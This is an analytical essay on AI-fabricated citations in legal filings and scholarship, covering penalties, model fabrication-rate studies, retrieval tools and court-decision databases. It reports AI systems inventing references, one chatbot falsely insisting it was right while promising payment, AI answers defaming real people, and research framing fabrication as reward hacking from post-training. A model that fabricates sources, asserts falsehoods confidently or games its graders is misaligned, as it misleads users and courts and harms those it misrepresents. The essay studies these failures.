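NeurIPS (2025) reserved the right to revoke a paper's publication status if its authors had used a model's references without checking their "correctness, existence and appropriateness". "Appropriateness" covers misattribution, since a real paper can be an inappropriate source for a claim. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, hallucinated citations also violate the conference's Code of Conduct. The ACL, the main association for research on language processing, rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference, after software flagged references and people confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The organisers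 held that it made no difference whether a person or a model had written the references.

arXiv, the server on which many scientists post papers before peer review, announced the best-known penalty in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said that "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked model output would bring a one-year ban. Hallucinated references count as such evidence, and so do stray remarks from a chatbot. According to Research Information, Dietterich's reasoning was that if the authors didn't check what the model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper." After the ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it.

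arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). Only some suspended authors must go through peer review first, and the restriction typically ends after three papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. It regards the ban as enforcement of standards it already had.

### Why the check falls to the author

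A person who signs a document assures readers that they can rely on it. The judge who referred the second *Ayinde* case to the Divisional Court wrote that courts must be able to rely "without question" on the integrity of the lawyers who appear before them. A judge who had to research every citation would be doing the lawyers' work. The ACL's organisers make a similar point about scholarship, where authors use citations to assert how one work relates to another, and later authors build on those assertions.

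The author can also check citations more easily than anyone else. Someone who cites a decision for what it contains should already have it open, and looking up a case name in a free database takes a minute or two. Checking is harder for outsiders. Xu and colleagues' assistants spent a month on the citations that software could not match. Economists would call the author the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm with the least effort. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, lists many tools that compare a whole reference list with public databases, though such tools cannot catch misattribution.

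Finally, careful users of the same models do not appear in the record. Suppose that two lawyers get the same fake case from the same chatbot, and one of them looks it up. Only the other lawyer's brief ends up in a database of AI errors, and the only difference between them is the check. Nobody knows how many such careful lawyers there are, so the argument shows that checking works but not how common it is.

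The details of *Ayinde* fit this account. The law centre that instructed the barrister did not check her citations. In the second case, 18 of the 45 cited cases do not exist, and one was attributed to the judge deciding the application. The solicitor had trusted his client, and a barrister who read the papers did not point out the fakes. The judgment does not mention anyone who looked up one of these cases before filing and got a misleading answer.

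### What a duty to check leaves unexplained

Rules of this kind explain how an invented case reaches a judge, but not why the model invented it. A trainee who finds no case on a point normally says so, and the supervisor checks for occasional mistakes. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases, it gave him invented ones. A supervisor whose trainee did that would check everything, and would also want to know what had gone wrong in the training.

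Holders of this view can reply that a court doesn't need to know why a model invented a citation. The court's job is to keep false authorities out, and a duty to check does that whatever caused the error. I think this reply would be sound for a judge, but for anyone asking what the record shows about models, it concedes that unchecked use explains only why fabrications go uncaught. The other accounts have to explain why models produce them.

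In *Ayinde*, the High Court of Justice considered one remedy aimed at the model, a tax tribunal's suggestion that people ask an AI tool not to answer if it is unsure. The court doubted that this materially reduces the risk and called checking against an authoritative source the critical safeguard. Experiments by Kalai and colleagues, in which models kept guessing despite a stated penalty, give some support to the court's doubt.

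### Whether warnings and penalties work

English lawyers had guidance well before *Ayinde*. Their regulators and the judiciary published it in late 2023, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, followed in January 2024. The judges in *Ayinde* concluded that guidance "on its own is insufficient" and told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures. In the United States, the count of cases passed a thousand within three years of *Mata*. If the fault lies in unchecked use, one might expect three years of publicity to have reduced such use.

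One reply is that use of AI has also grown, so the count could rise even if each user had become more careful. Another is that people can ignore a warning without penalty. Serious penalties for authors are recent, and it is too early to judge the effects of Florida's rule or arXiv's ban.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for at least one group. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a sardonically titled blog post, argues that authors who don't make time to check a model's citations either misunderstand its errors or don't care enough about getting facts right. Machine learning researchers can seldom plead the former. They may simply find that checking isn't worth the time. An author who skips the check loses out only if the list contains an invention and somebody notices, so skipping pays when:

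time spent checking > chance of an invention × chance of detection × cost of the penalty

Suppose that checking 30 references takes two and a half hours, that there is a 20 percent chance at least one is invented, and that readers would notice one time in ten. Skipping the check saves the author time on average unless being caught would mean at least 125 hours of lost work. If a better model lowers the 20 percent to 2 percent, that threshold rises to 1,250 hours, or about 156 eight-hour days. Few people calculate like this, and the calculation leaves out conscience. But it suggests that better models weaken the incentive to check, unless penalties or detection also increase.

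Both are contested. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College quoted in Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, compares invented references to a speeding offence that shouldn't bring "the death penalty". The NeurIPS board was also lenient. In a statement quoted by Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, it said that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, because an author may have given a model a partial description of a work and asked it to format the entry. Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment showed that this does happen. An invented reference is therefore strong evidence that nobody checked the bibliography, but weaker evidence about the results. The blog post counters that tolerance encourages authors to hand even more responsibility to models.

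Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* casts doubt on whether arXiv can enforce its ban. Sigurðsson concedes that detection tools go out of date quickly, as models change and users adapt.

Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (2026), would rather change how authors produce references. Each paper would carry machine-readable records from the agencies that register DOIs, and software could compare those records with the originals. But Spinellis doubts that even this addresses the real problem, which is that authors pad papers with works they hardly use. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no references. Spinellis would have venues ask for fewer references, each tied to a claim, to correct a careless citation habit that is older than chatbots.

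### Whether providers share the responsibility

Some people have sued the companies that run the models. Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (2026), discusses four such disputes from China, Germany and the United States. The courts disagree on how far a company can rely on its users to be careful.

The German ruling went furthest. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that Google's AI Overview, a summary shown with search results, had wrongly linked two Munich publishers to fraud and subscription traps. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The Munich court rejected this and held that the summary was Google's own statement because it evaluated and reworded the search results. Google said it would appeal.

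In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim.

A student in China sued after a chatbot gave wrong information about a university campus, insisted that the information was correct and promised 100,000 yuan if it was not. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so the student had to show fault and harm. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*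 (2026) explains that the company had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users about errors. If checking citations against a database became common in the industry, a company whose chatbot did not do so might be at fault.

Chinese companies have also lost. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) records a ruling against Baidu, whose AI answers had falsely stated that a lawyer had been sentenced to prison. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports a similar outcome, again without strict liability. (The two may describe the same dispute.)

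None of these rulings concerns an invented citation in a filing. The Munich publishers could not have checked what Google told its users about them, whereas a lawyer can check a case before filing it and has promised to do so. Holding a company liable for defamation therefore doesn't excuse the lawyer. Chinese judges seem to accept both ideas, since IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* summarises guidance from the country's highest court that AI may assist in proceedings without replacing human responsibility. Still, the Munich ruling counts against the strongest form of the view, that a company bears no responsibility for an error its users could have caught.

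### How to tell the two explanations apart

The table takes up the earlier illustration of 200,000 references written with AI and varies only the model and the checking.

| Share invented | Share of inventions that survive checking | Inventions in filings or papers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 100 |
| 5% | 1% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 100% | 1,000 |

A tenfold better model and tenfold better checking have the same effect on the count, so the count alone cannot show whether models or users are more to blame. In the last row, the model has improved but users have stopped checking, which cancels the benefit.

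An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would randomly assign lawyers one of two versions of a model to use when writing briefs without web search. Both versions would have the same knowledge, but one would decline to answer more readily. Some lawyers would follow a fixed checking routine, and the rest would work as they normally do. If the version that declines more often led to fewer fabricated citations in the finished briefs in both groups, that would support the view that training models to guess is a large part of the problem. If this advantage disappeared among lawyers working normally, because they trusted the better model and checked less, users' habits would matter more.

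The closest available evidence comes from Tay, who checked 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found that none was invented. Such tools retrieve real papers, and ordinary code can then confirm that each citation matches one of them. Changing the tool can therefore remove most invented citations without making users more careful, which weakens the view that the fault lies entirely with users. But Tay's test was small and had no chatbot group for comparison. It also doesn't favour the view that models are trained to guess, because these tools add a search and a check without changing how readily the model guesses.

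## The view that newer models and search tools are ending the problem

Invented references may be a defect of early chatbots that better products are already removing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* describes this as the dominant view. On this view, a model invents a reference because it hasn't learned a real one. Larger models have learned more of the literature, and a model with search can look references up instead of relying on what it learned. Invented references should therefore disappear even if developers don't change how they grade models and people don't check references more carefully.

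Early results are consistent with this view. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short literature reviews like those American universities expect from first-year students, on topics ranging from the health effects of e-cigarettes to the original purpose of Stonehenge. They looked up all 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 18 percent. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, treats these rates as the baseline for later work. Three more reductions of the same proportion as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would bring the rate below 1 percent.

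A writer for McGill University spent a few days trying to provoke errors in Consensus, an academic search tool, and put the same four science questions to eight AI systems. The writer found many of the old problems "dramatically reduced", though smaller ones remained that an enthusiastic user might miss.

Even a rate of 1 percent would leave many invented references for people who don't check. If each reference in a list of 30 is equally and independently likely to be invented, the chance of at least one invention is 99.7 percent at GPT-4's old rate, 26 percent at a rate of 1 percent, and 3 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. Use of language models has also grown, and invented references in published papers were still increasing in early 2026. To end the problem, newer models and search tools would have to make the rate very low, not just lower, on the requests that people really make.

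### How far newer models have improved

Naser asked ten commercial models for references in four academic fields and checked the 69,557 results against three scholarly databases. He gave each reference up to 60 points for its title and up to 20 each for its authors and year, and counted any reference scoring below 80 as invented. By this rule, the share of invented references ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

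The rule is strict enough to count a reference as fabricated when its authors and year are right but its title is only half right. Such a reference scores 70 and may well be a garbled version of a real paper. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, look up 75 references that scored between 65 and 79. The model judged 71 of them real, though language models are unreliable judges of references, so this check is weaker than a manual one. If the whole band counts as real, the fabrication rate across all ten models falls from 41.7 to 17.4 percent, with the best model at 9.3 percent and the worst at 23.8 percent.

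Comparisons within a model family are more useful than the overall rates, because the models answered the same prompts.

| Comparison | Invented, strict rule | Invented, looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Older to newer: GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini | 45.3% to 11.4% | 16.7% to 9.3% |
| Older to newer: Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5 | 48.8% to 56.8% | 19.2% to 22.8% |
| Smaller to larger: GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini | 23.3% to 11.4% | 17.8% to 9.3% |
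| Smaller to larger: Llama 4 Scout to Maverick | 49.4% to 33.5% | 18.0% to 11.8% |

The larger model did better in both pairs, as the hopeful view predicts, but the newer model did better in only one. GPT-5-mini wrote fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini (3,555 against 7,824). Since references later in a list tend to be less accurate, some of its improvement may come from shorter lists rather than wider knowledge of papers.

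Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models released from March 2023 to May 2026. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without web search. A reply counted as invented if the title it gave matched nothing in four indexes. Of the 24,518 replies, 55.4 percent were invented. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 percent.

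The progress is clearer in individual models. GPT-4o named a real paper with a working identifier in 47.1 percent of its replies, and GPT-5.5 did so in 75.8 percent. But GPT-5.5 also got the journal, year and authors right in only 48.1 percent of replies, and no model did better than 54.6 percent. The usual mistake was to give the correct first author and then invent the co-authors. Topaz and colleagues point out that newer models may do better partly because their training data run to a later date.

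Not everyone uses the best model, either. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI lets anyone download, invented 78.6 and 89.2 percent of their references in the same test. The smallest model tested, Ministral 3B, invented 98.4 percent and never produced a real paper with a working identifier. As long as people run small or old models, the average model-written reference will be worse than the best models' results suggest.

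None of these tests includes a model released after May 2026, so they cannot show whether the latest models have come closer to zero.

### Why the rates differ so widely

Xu and colleagues measured an invention rate of 50.9 percent for GPT-5, while Naser measured 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the same family. The smaller model is unlikely to know more papers, so most of the gap must come from differences between the tests.

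Xu and colleagues used a prompt that would push almost any model to invent references. It required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references related to a given paper and ruled out empty lists, explanations and apologies. A model that knew only six suitable papers had to make up the rest or disobey. The researchers expected 375,440 references from their 13 models and could extract 331,809, of which 50.3 percent matched no real work. DeepSeek's V3.1 had the lowest rate of unmatched references, at 14.2 percent.

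Even within one test, models invent far more references on obscure subjects. The same DeepSeek model invented 2.6 percent of its references in computer vision and 52.5 percent in a catch-all category for other computer science. Averaged over all 13 models, the rate was 28.8 percent for research on language processing and 80.2 percent for digital libraries. Naser found a similar pattern, with the lowest rate in AI and language processing and the highest in structural engineering, whose journals are mostly behind paywalls. In neurocritical care, a small medical subspecialty, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that 27 percent of the references from GPT and 50 percent of those from Grok did not exist.

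In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o fabricates more citations on obscure topics. They had it write literature reviews on major depression, binge-eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which differ in how well the public knows them and how much research exists. *Study Maps the Conditions That Trigger AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a summary of the experiment, reports that 35 of the 176 references did not exist. The fabrication rate was 6 percent for depression and 28 or 29 percent for the two less familiar disorders.

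Linardon and colleagues also compared general reviews with specialised ones. For binge-eating disorder, 16.7 percent of the references in the general review were invented. That is well below the rate for the disorder as a whole, so the specialised review must have had a much higher rate. This is to be expected, since a broad request lets a model choose the papers it can cite most accurately and a narrow one removes that choice. But for body dysmorphic disorder, the citation errors were worse in the general review. There were six reviews in all, so each comparison rests on a single pair of texts, and I wouldn't put much weight on either.

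Naser's much larger sample gives firmer evidence that wording matters. All ten models invented more references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" ones than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones, with pooled rates of 74.1 and 55.0 percent. Both rates are above the audit's overall rate of 41.7 percent, so they probably cover only some of the prompts, and the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. When Naser gave the models the same topics without asking for references, none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation.

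References with recent dates are more often invented, which is a serious difficulty for the idea that bigger models will solve the problem. Among the references that Xu and colleagues collected, the invented share rose from 27.6 percent for those dated 2000 to 98.8 percent for those dated 2025. A model has no stored knowledge of papers published after its training data ended. A new release moves that date forward, but papers keep appearing after it. Avoiding invented references to recent work therefore depends entirely on search, or on the model indicating that it lacks the information.

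### Knowing more and declining more

A model can invent fewer references by citing real papers more often or by declining more requests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention in the biomedical test, 10.2 percent, but it declined 52.1 percent of the requests. Of its replies that gave a reference, 21.3 percent gave an invented one. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined, invented references in 13.0 percent of its replies.

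Opus 4.6 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6 percent of its replies. Opus 4.8, a later model, named a real paper in at most 37.7 percent, because it declined to name a paper or invented one in all the others. Its users saw fewer invented papers, but also about 40 fewer real ones per 100 requests.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the right answer was. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues had removed was itself a fabrication from the published literature. The model could not recover the missing reference, but it could still suggest a real paper on the subject, and the scoring accepted any real paper. Declining was a reasonable reply to many of these requests. Only two of the 26 models, both made by Anthropic, declined in more than 3 percent of cases, so there is no sign that models learn to abstain just by improving in general, and developers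 have to train them to do it.

In pre-registered experiments for *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi put 900 questions to versions of several open models saved at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8 percent for the pretrained versions and 56.7 percent for the post-trained ones. Models learn most of their facts before post-training, so if ignorance alone caused fabrication, the two rates should have been much closer.

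Naboulsi also changed only the prompt. Asking for citations raised the rate in post-trained models by 47.8 percentage points more than in pretrained ones. Asking only for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so the extra mistakes were not just a result of writing more.

These results are a problem for the hopeful view, but they don't prove that developers reward invention. Naboulsi concedes that instruction-following could explain them, since an assistant asked for citations tries to provide some, while a pretrained model may carry on with the text. The prediction that post-training would raise invention most where fabricating is most tempting also failed. And the models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, which is small for late 2026. The experiments do establish that knowledge isn't the only thing that matters. A model that knows more will face fewer questions it can't answer,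 but its training still affects what it does with the rest.

### What web search changes

Search should help most with recent and obscure papers, and Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether it does. They used 931 papers in three groups: highly cited papers from before 2023, papers with few citations, and papers from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash searched the web for 97.4 percent of the requests. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that if search fully made up for what a model hadn't learned, accuracy should have been about equal in the three groups.

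| Papers | Details correct | Page numbers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Few citations, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% |

The models did much worse when they had to find a paper's details online than they did with famous papers, for which they apparently still relied on memory. Search quality also seems to matter, because Gemini got 83.4 percent of the details right for recent papers, while GPT-5 and Claude got less than 60 percent.

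Each prompt in this experiment named a real paper, so the test measured how well a model copies details. Only 1.8 percent of the details were made up, while 10.1 percent were missing and some came from a different real paper. The result therefore doesn't show a failure to stop invention. A person who gives a model only a topic runs a different risk, which this experiment doesn't measure.

The researchers also wrote a program that fetches a paper's official record from its identifier, and had the model correct its first attempt against that record. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent. When the model searched and corrected in a single step, it introduced errors into 4.8 percent of the details that had been right, compared with 0.8 percent when the two steps were separate.

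Xu and colleagues got a much more discouraging result when they switched on search and step-by-step reasoning together. The average invention rate rose from 52.7 to 54.8 percent, and GPT-5's rose from 42.5 to 59.0 percent. But they controlled the models through a third-party service, and they acknowledge that its switches may not match each company's own search system. The prompt also still demanded a fixed number of references. A working search seems unlikely to make GPT-5 invent that many more papers, so the switch probably didn't do what its name suggests.

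Legal research tools should be a fairer test, because they search a database of real cases before they answer. Magesh and colleagues (posted in 2024, published in a journal in 2025) found that several commercial tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Naboulsi cites this as evidence that fabrication persists "in a setting built to prevent it". But the range combines false statements of law, misattributions and any invented cases, because the study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited did not support it. A tool could therefore reach 33 percent without inventing any cases. The result is strong evidence that lawyers must read what these tools cite, but it says little about whether the cited cases exist.

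### Tools that check references in code

Some academic search tools go a step further and do not trust the model to copy a reference at all. Tay describes how such a system can work:

1. The software searches an index of papers and gives each result a label, such as R1 or R2.
2. The model writes an answer and puts these labels where the citations should go.
3. Ordinary code compares every label in the answer with the list of results. If a label isn't on the list, the model has to try again.
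4. Code replaces each valid label with the reference stored in the index.

The model never writes a title, an author or a page number, so it can't make one up. It could still write a label that doesn't exist, but the code would always catch that. Consensus promises on its website that "Every paper we cite is guaranteed to be real", and this design makes the promise believable if the index contains only real papers.

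Tay's check of 100 references from Consensus and Undermind supports this view. An automated checker matched 93 with confidence, although 14 of those had small errors such as a wrong year. It flagged the other seven as suspicious. Tay looked these up by hand and found that all were real works with faulty records, for instance a missing DOI or a title from an earlier version.

A hundred references are too few to establish that the rate of invention is near zero. If they are treated as a random sample, finding no inventions is still compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate of almost 3 percent. At that rate, a list of 30 references would contain an invention about 60 percent of the time. Bringing the upper limit down to 0.1 percent would take roughly 3,000 references with no inventions. The design is a better reason for confidence than the sample. Tay also cites a 2024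 comparison by Aljamaan and colleagues in which two dedicated tools, Elicit and SciSpace, produced essentially no fabricated references, unlike ChatGPT, Bing and Perplexity. Bing and Perplexity both search the web, so searching alone evidently did not account for the difference.

The check guarantees only that the cited paper exists. The model may attach R1 to a claim that came from R2, or overstate what the paper found, and the label will still pass. The check also depends on the index. Tay warns that if an academic index takes in fake papers or records of fake references, the code will accept them.

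### A nonexistent precedent from a web search

The open web offers much less protection than a curated index, as a prosecutor's mistake in England in 2026 seems to show. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, had charged a boy over an offence allegedly committed when he was 11. His solicitors asked it to reconsider, but in April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue and wrote up the reasons. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the CPS disclosed this record in October, less than two weeks before a High Court hearing on the decision, and that the boy's lawyers then found three references in it to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, a case that does not exist.

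The prosecutor said in a witness statement that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in the record were not in that case either. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). Several of the principles attributed to *R v J* in the record were uncontroversial, and the court rejected the criticisms of the others.

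The judges did not say where the citation came from. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported in November that it understood the source to be an AI response generated during an internet search. If that is right, the prosecutor may have typed a question into a search engine, as lawyers do every day, and mistaken the AI answer at the top of the page for a search result. She may never have opened a chatbot.

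The model may have invented the citation in that answer despite having search results in front of it, or it may have repeated an invented case that was already online. Tay argues in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that the web is already contaminated with fake references and that any system relying on web search inherits them. A better model would help with the problem of inventing citations, but to avoid repeating fake ones it would need to doubt what it found or look the case up in an official database.

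The incident also shows why search could make people less careful. In 2023, Schwartz wrongly believed that ChatGPT was a search engine. A lawyer who believes the same of an AI answer on a search page is largely right, which makes the remaining errors harder to suspect. According to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), an account of the Guardian's report in the Ukrainian legal outlet Закон і Бізнес, the CPS said it already required a person to check AI output, and it has since reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources.

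### What search leaves, and a test that would settle it

Retrieval with a check in code can remove nearly all invented references without making the model any less likely to guess. With Schwartz's request, for example, if no decision held that bankruptcy pauses the treaty's deadline, a tool that can cite only real cases could either report that it found nothing or cite a real case for something the case doesn't say. The check doesn't affect that choice. So a model in the habit of always answering might misattribute claims to real sources instead of inventing sources.

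For this reason, a count of nonexistent references from search tools isn't enough to determine whether the underlying defect is disappearing. A better test would put the same questions to several generations of models from the same developer, each without search, with the company's own web search, and with search plus a check in code. The questions would include some with well-known answers, some with obscure answers, and some with no answer. The prompts would use ordinary wording and allow the model to reply that it found nothing. Researchers would count invented references, misattributions, wrong details and abstentions separately, because a fall in one can hide a rise in another.

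The questions without an answer are the most informative, because neither more knowledge nor better search can produce a correct reference for them. If newer models increasingly replied that they had found nothing, while still answering the obscure questions correctly, the hopeful view would be right about the models as well as the tools. If they stopped inventing cases only when code prevented it, and cited irrelevant real ones instead, developers would have removed the most visible symptom, but the models would still be guessing.

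## Invented cases in court filings and why the count keeps rising

By late November 2026, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI hallucinations had 2,334 entries, more than three times as many as at the end of 2025. The total can only go up, but the number of new decisions rose steeply during 2025 and then seems to have fallen in each quarter of 2026. A good explanation has to account for both the rise and the fall. The models may have changed, more people may be using them for legal work, or judges and opponents may have become better at finding fakes.

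### How Charlotin builds the database

Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common hallucinations were. Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Each entry gives the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool, the errors and the outcome.

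The database includes a decision if it discusses AI use more than in passing and the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions that leave the use of AI unconfirmed. According to its page, the database doesn't track "the (necessarily wider) universe of all fake citations". For instance, a fake citation that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about it would not appear.

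The earliest entries show how much judgment this takes. In April 2023, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer over a submission that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT. Charlotin lists it as a fabricated submission, although it involved no invented precedent. The next month, an Australian appeal court found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities, and thought a program such as ChatGPT might have helped him. An entry from Manchester is based on a report in a legal magazine because it is unclear whether the court ever issued a formal decision.

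The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases, but it adds only one to the total.

### A rising total and a falling flow

Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions by the last days of 2025, roughly 90 percent of them from that year. Charlotin said he was adding two or three cases a day in September and five or six by December. The table combines the 712 figure with later totals from the database's page, from Robert and from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and downloaded the whole database in October 2026.

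| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 also fall, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had 117 for the fourth.

Some of this decline may come from delays in finding decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390. If they cover every country and go by the date of the decision, the other 944 entries must date from before 2026. But the database had only about 712 entries at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found around 230 of the older decisions later, a third more than he had at the time. The apparent fall between the first and third quarters of 2026 could still disappear, because the third-quarter figure would have to grow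 by only 23 percent to match the first quarter's.

The slower pace of additions since October is better evidence of a real decline, because additions include older decisions as well as new ones. But the pace also depends on how much time Charlotin puts in, and he told Bloomberg Law in December 2025 that the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

### Who files them, and with which tools

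The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 decisions in October, or 68 percent, and dozens of other countries accounted for the rest. These shares are a poor guide to where lawyers are most careless. Charlotin says his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there.

Of the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The remaining 20 or so involve experts, judges, prosecutors and others. Only about one in six plaintiffs in federal civil suits has no lawyer, so self-represented people are heavily overrepresented in the database, though the comparison is rough because the database also covers state courts and defendants. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who analysed an earlier version of the data, pointed out in a passage Willison quotes that these people rely on free or cheap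 AI tools because they can't afford a lawyer. They usually lack access to Westlaw or Lexis too, which makes it harder to check citations.

By Vaquill's count, entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. Only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction, and some record no more than a warning.

It is usually unknown which tool produced the error. Among the lawyers' entries, 321 give the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". Vaquill found a named tool in only 117:

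| Tool named | Entries involving American lawyers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or a GPT model | about 57 |
| Products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis | roughly 30 to 40 |
| Claude | 14 |
| Copilot | 6 |
| Gemini | 5 |
| Perplexity | 3 |

ChatGPT's lead probably reflects how many people use it, and the table can't show which tool invents cases most often. The presence of legal products is more surprising. In *Farris*, a federal appeals case from April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. As in the study by Magesh and colleagues, though, the errors may involve real cases that were misquoted or misdescribed rather than invented ones.

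In the early years, the usual problem was wholly invented legal authorities. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, an individual's analysis of the database, found that 91 percent of 342 American decisions up to October 2025 involved made-up cases or citations. The mix may have changed since. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law (quoted in Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

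### The British tracker

Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate list of British incidents. Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, counted 76 on 3 September, and by 28 October the number had reached 100. In February 2025 he knew of only two or three. He had expected the technology to improve enough by now that this would no longer be a significant problem, but writes that he "was proved wrong".

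Many of the 24 entries added in under eight weeks may be older decisions, because Lee adds decisions as he finds them and as readers send them in, so the increase does not necessarily conflict with the decline in Charlotin's figures. Lee (2026) cautions in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that the list includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones, and that an entry does not establish that anybody used AI, acted dishonestly or committed misconduct. Two entries may also come from the same judgment.

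Lee provisionally classifies 64 percent of the entries under people without a lawyer, 18 percent under lawyers and law firms, and 18 percent as mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals account for 24 percent of entries, the High Court for 17 percent and the Court of Appeal for 1 percent. Lee warns against using the split between lawyers and others to compare their error rates, since the list describes only the cases in it.

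Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports a much smaller count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases from 2026 in England and Wales. The two British totals differ mainly because they cover different things. The Bureau's count covers one year and leaves out Scotland and Northern Ireland. It also includes problems unrelated to citations, such as a police officer who had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement meant to make the judge cry.

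### What an invented case looks like

An invented case usually looks ordinary. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the errors in American filings into types and gave real examples. The table shows four of them. (The fifth is a correct citation with the wrong page number.)

| Type of error | Example from a filing | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| No such case | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974) | Nothing |
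| Name and number don't match | *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, 2019 WL 1396975 | The number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| False quotation | A sentence about courts' power to punish bad faith, credited to *Chambers v. NASCO* | The case is real but lacks the sentence |
| Misrepresented holding | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, on what someone suing for defamation must prove | The case is real but doesn't discuss this |

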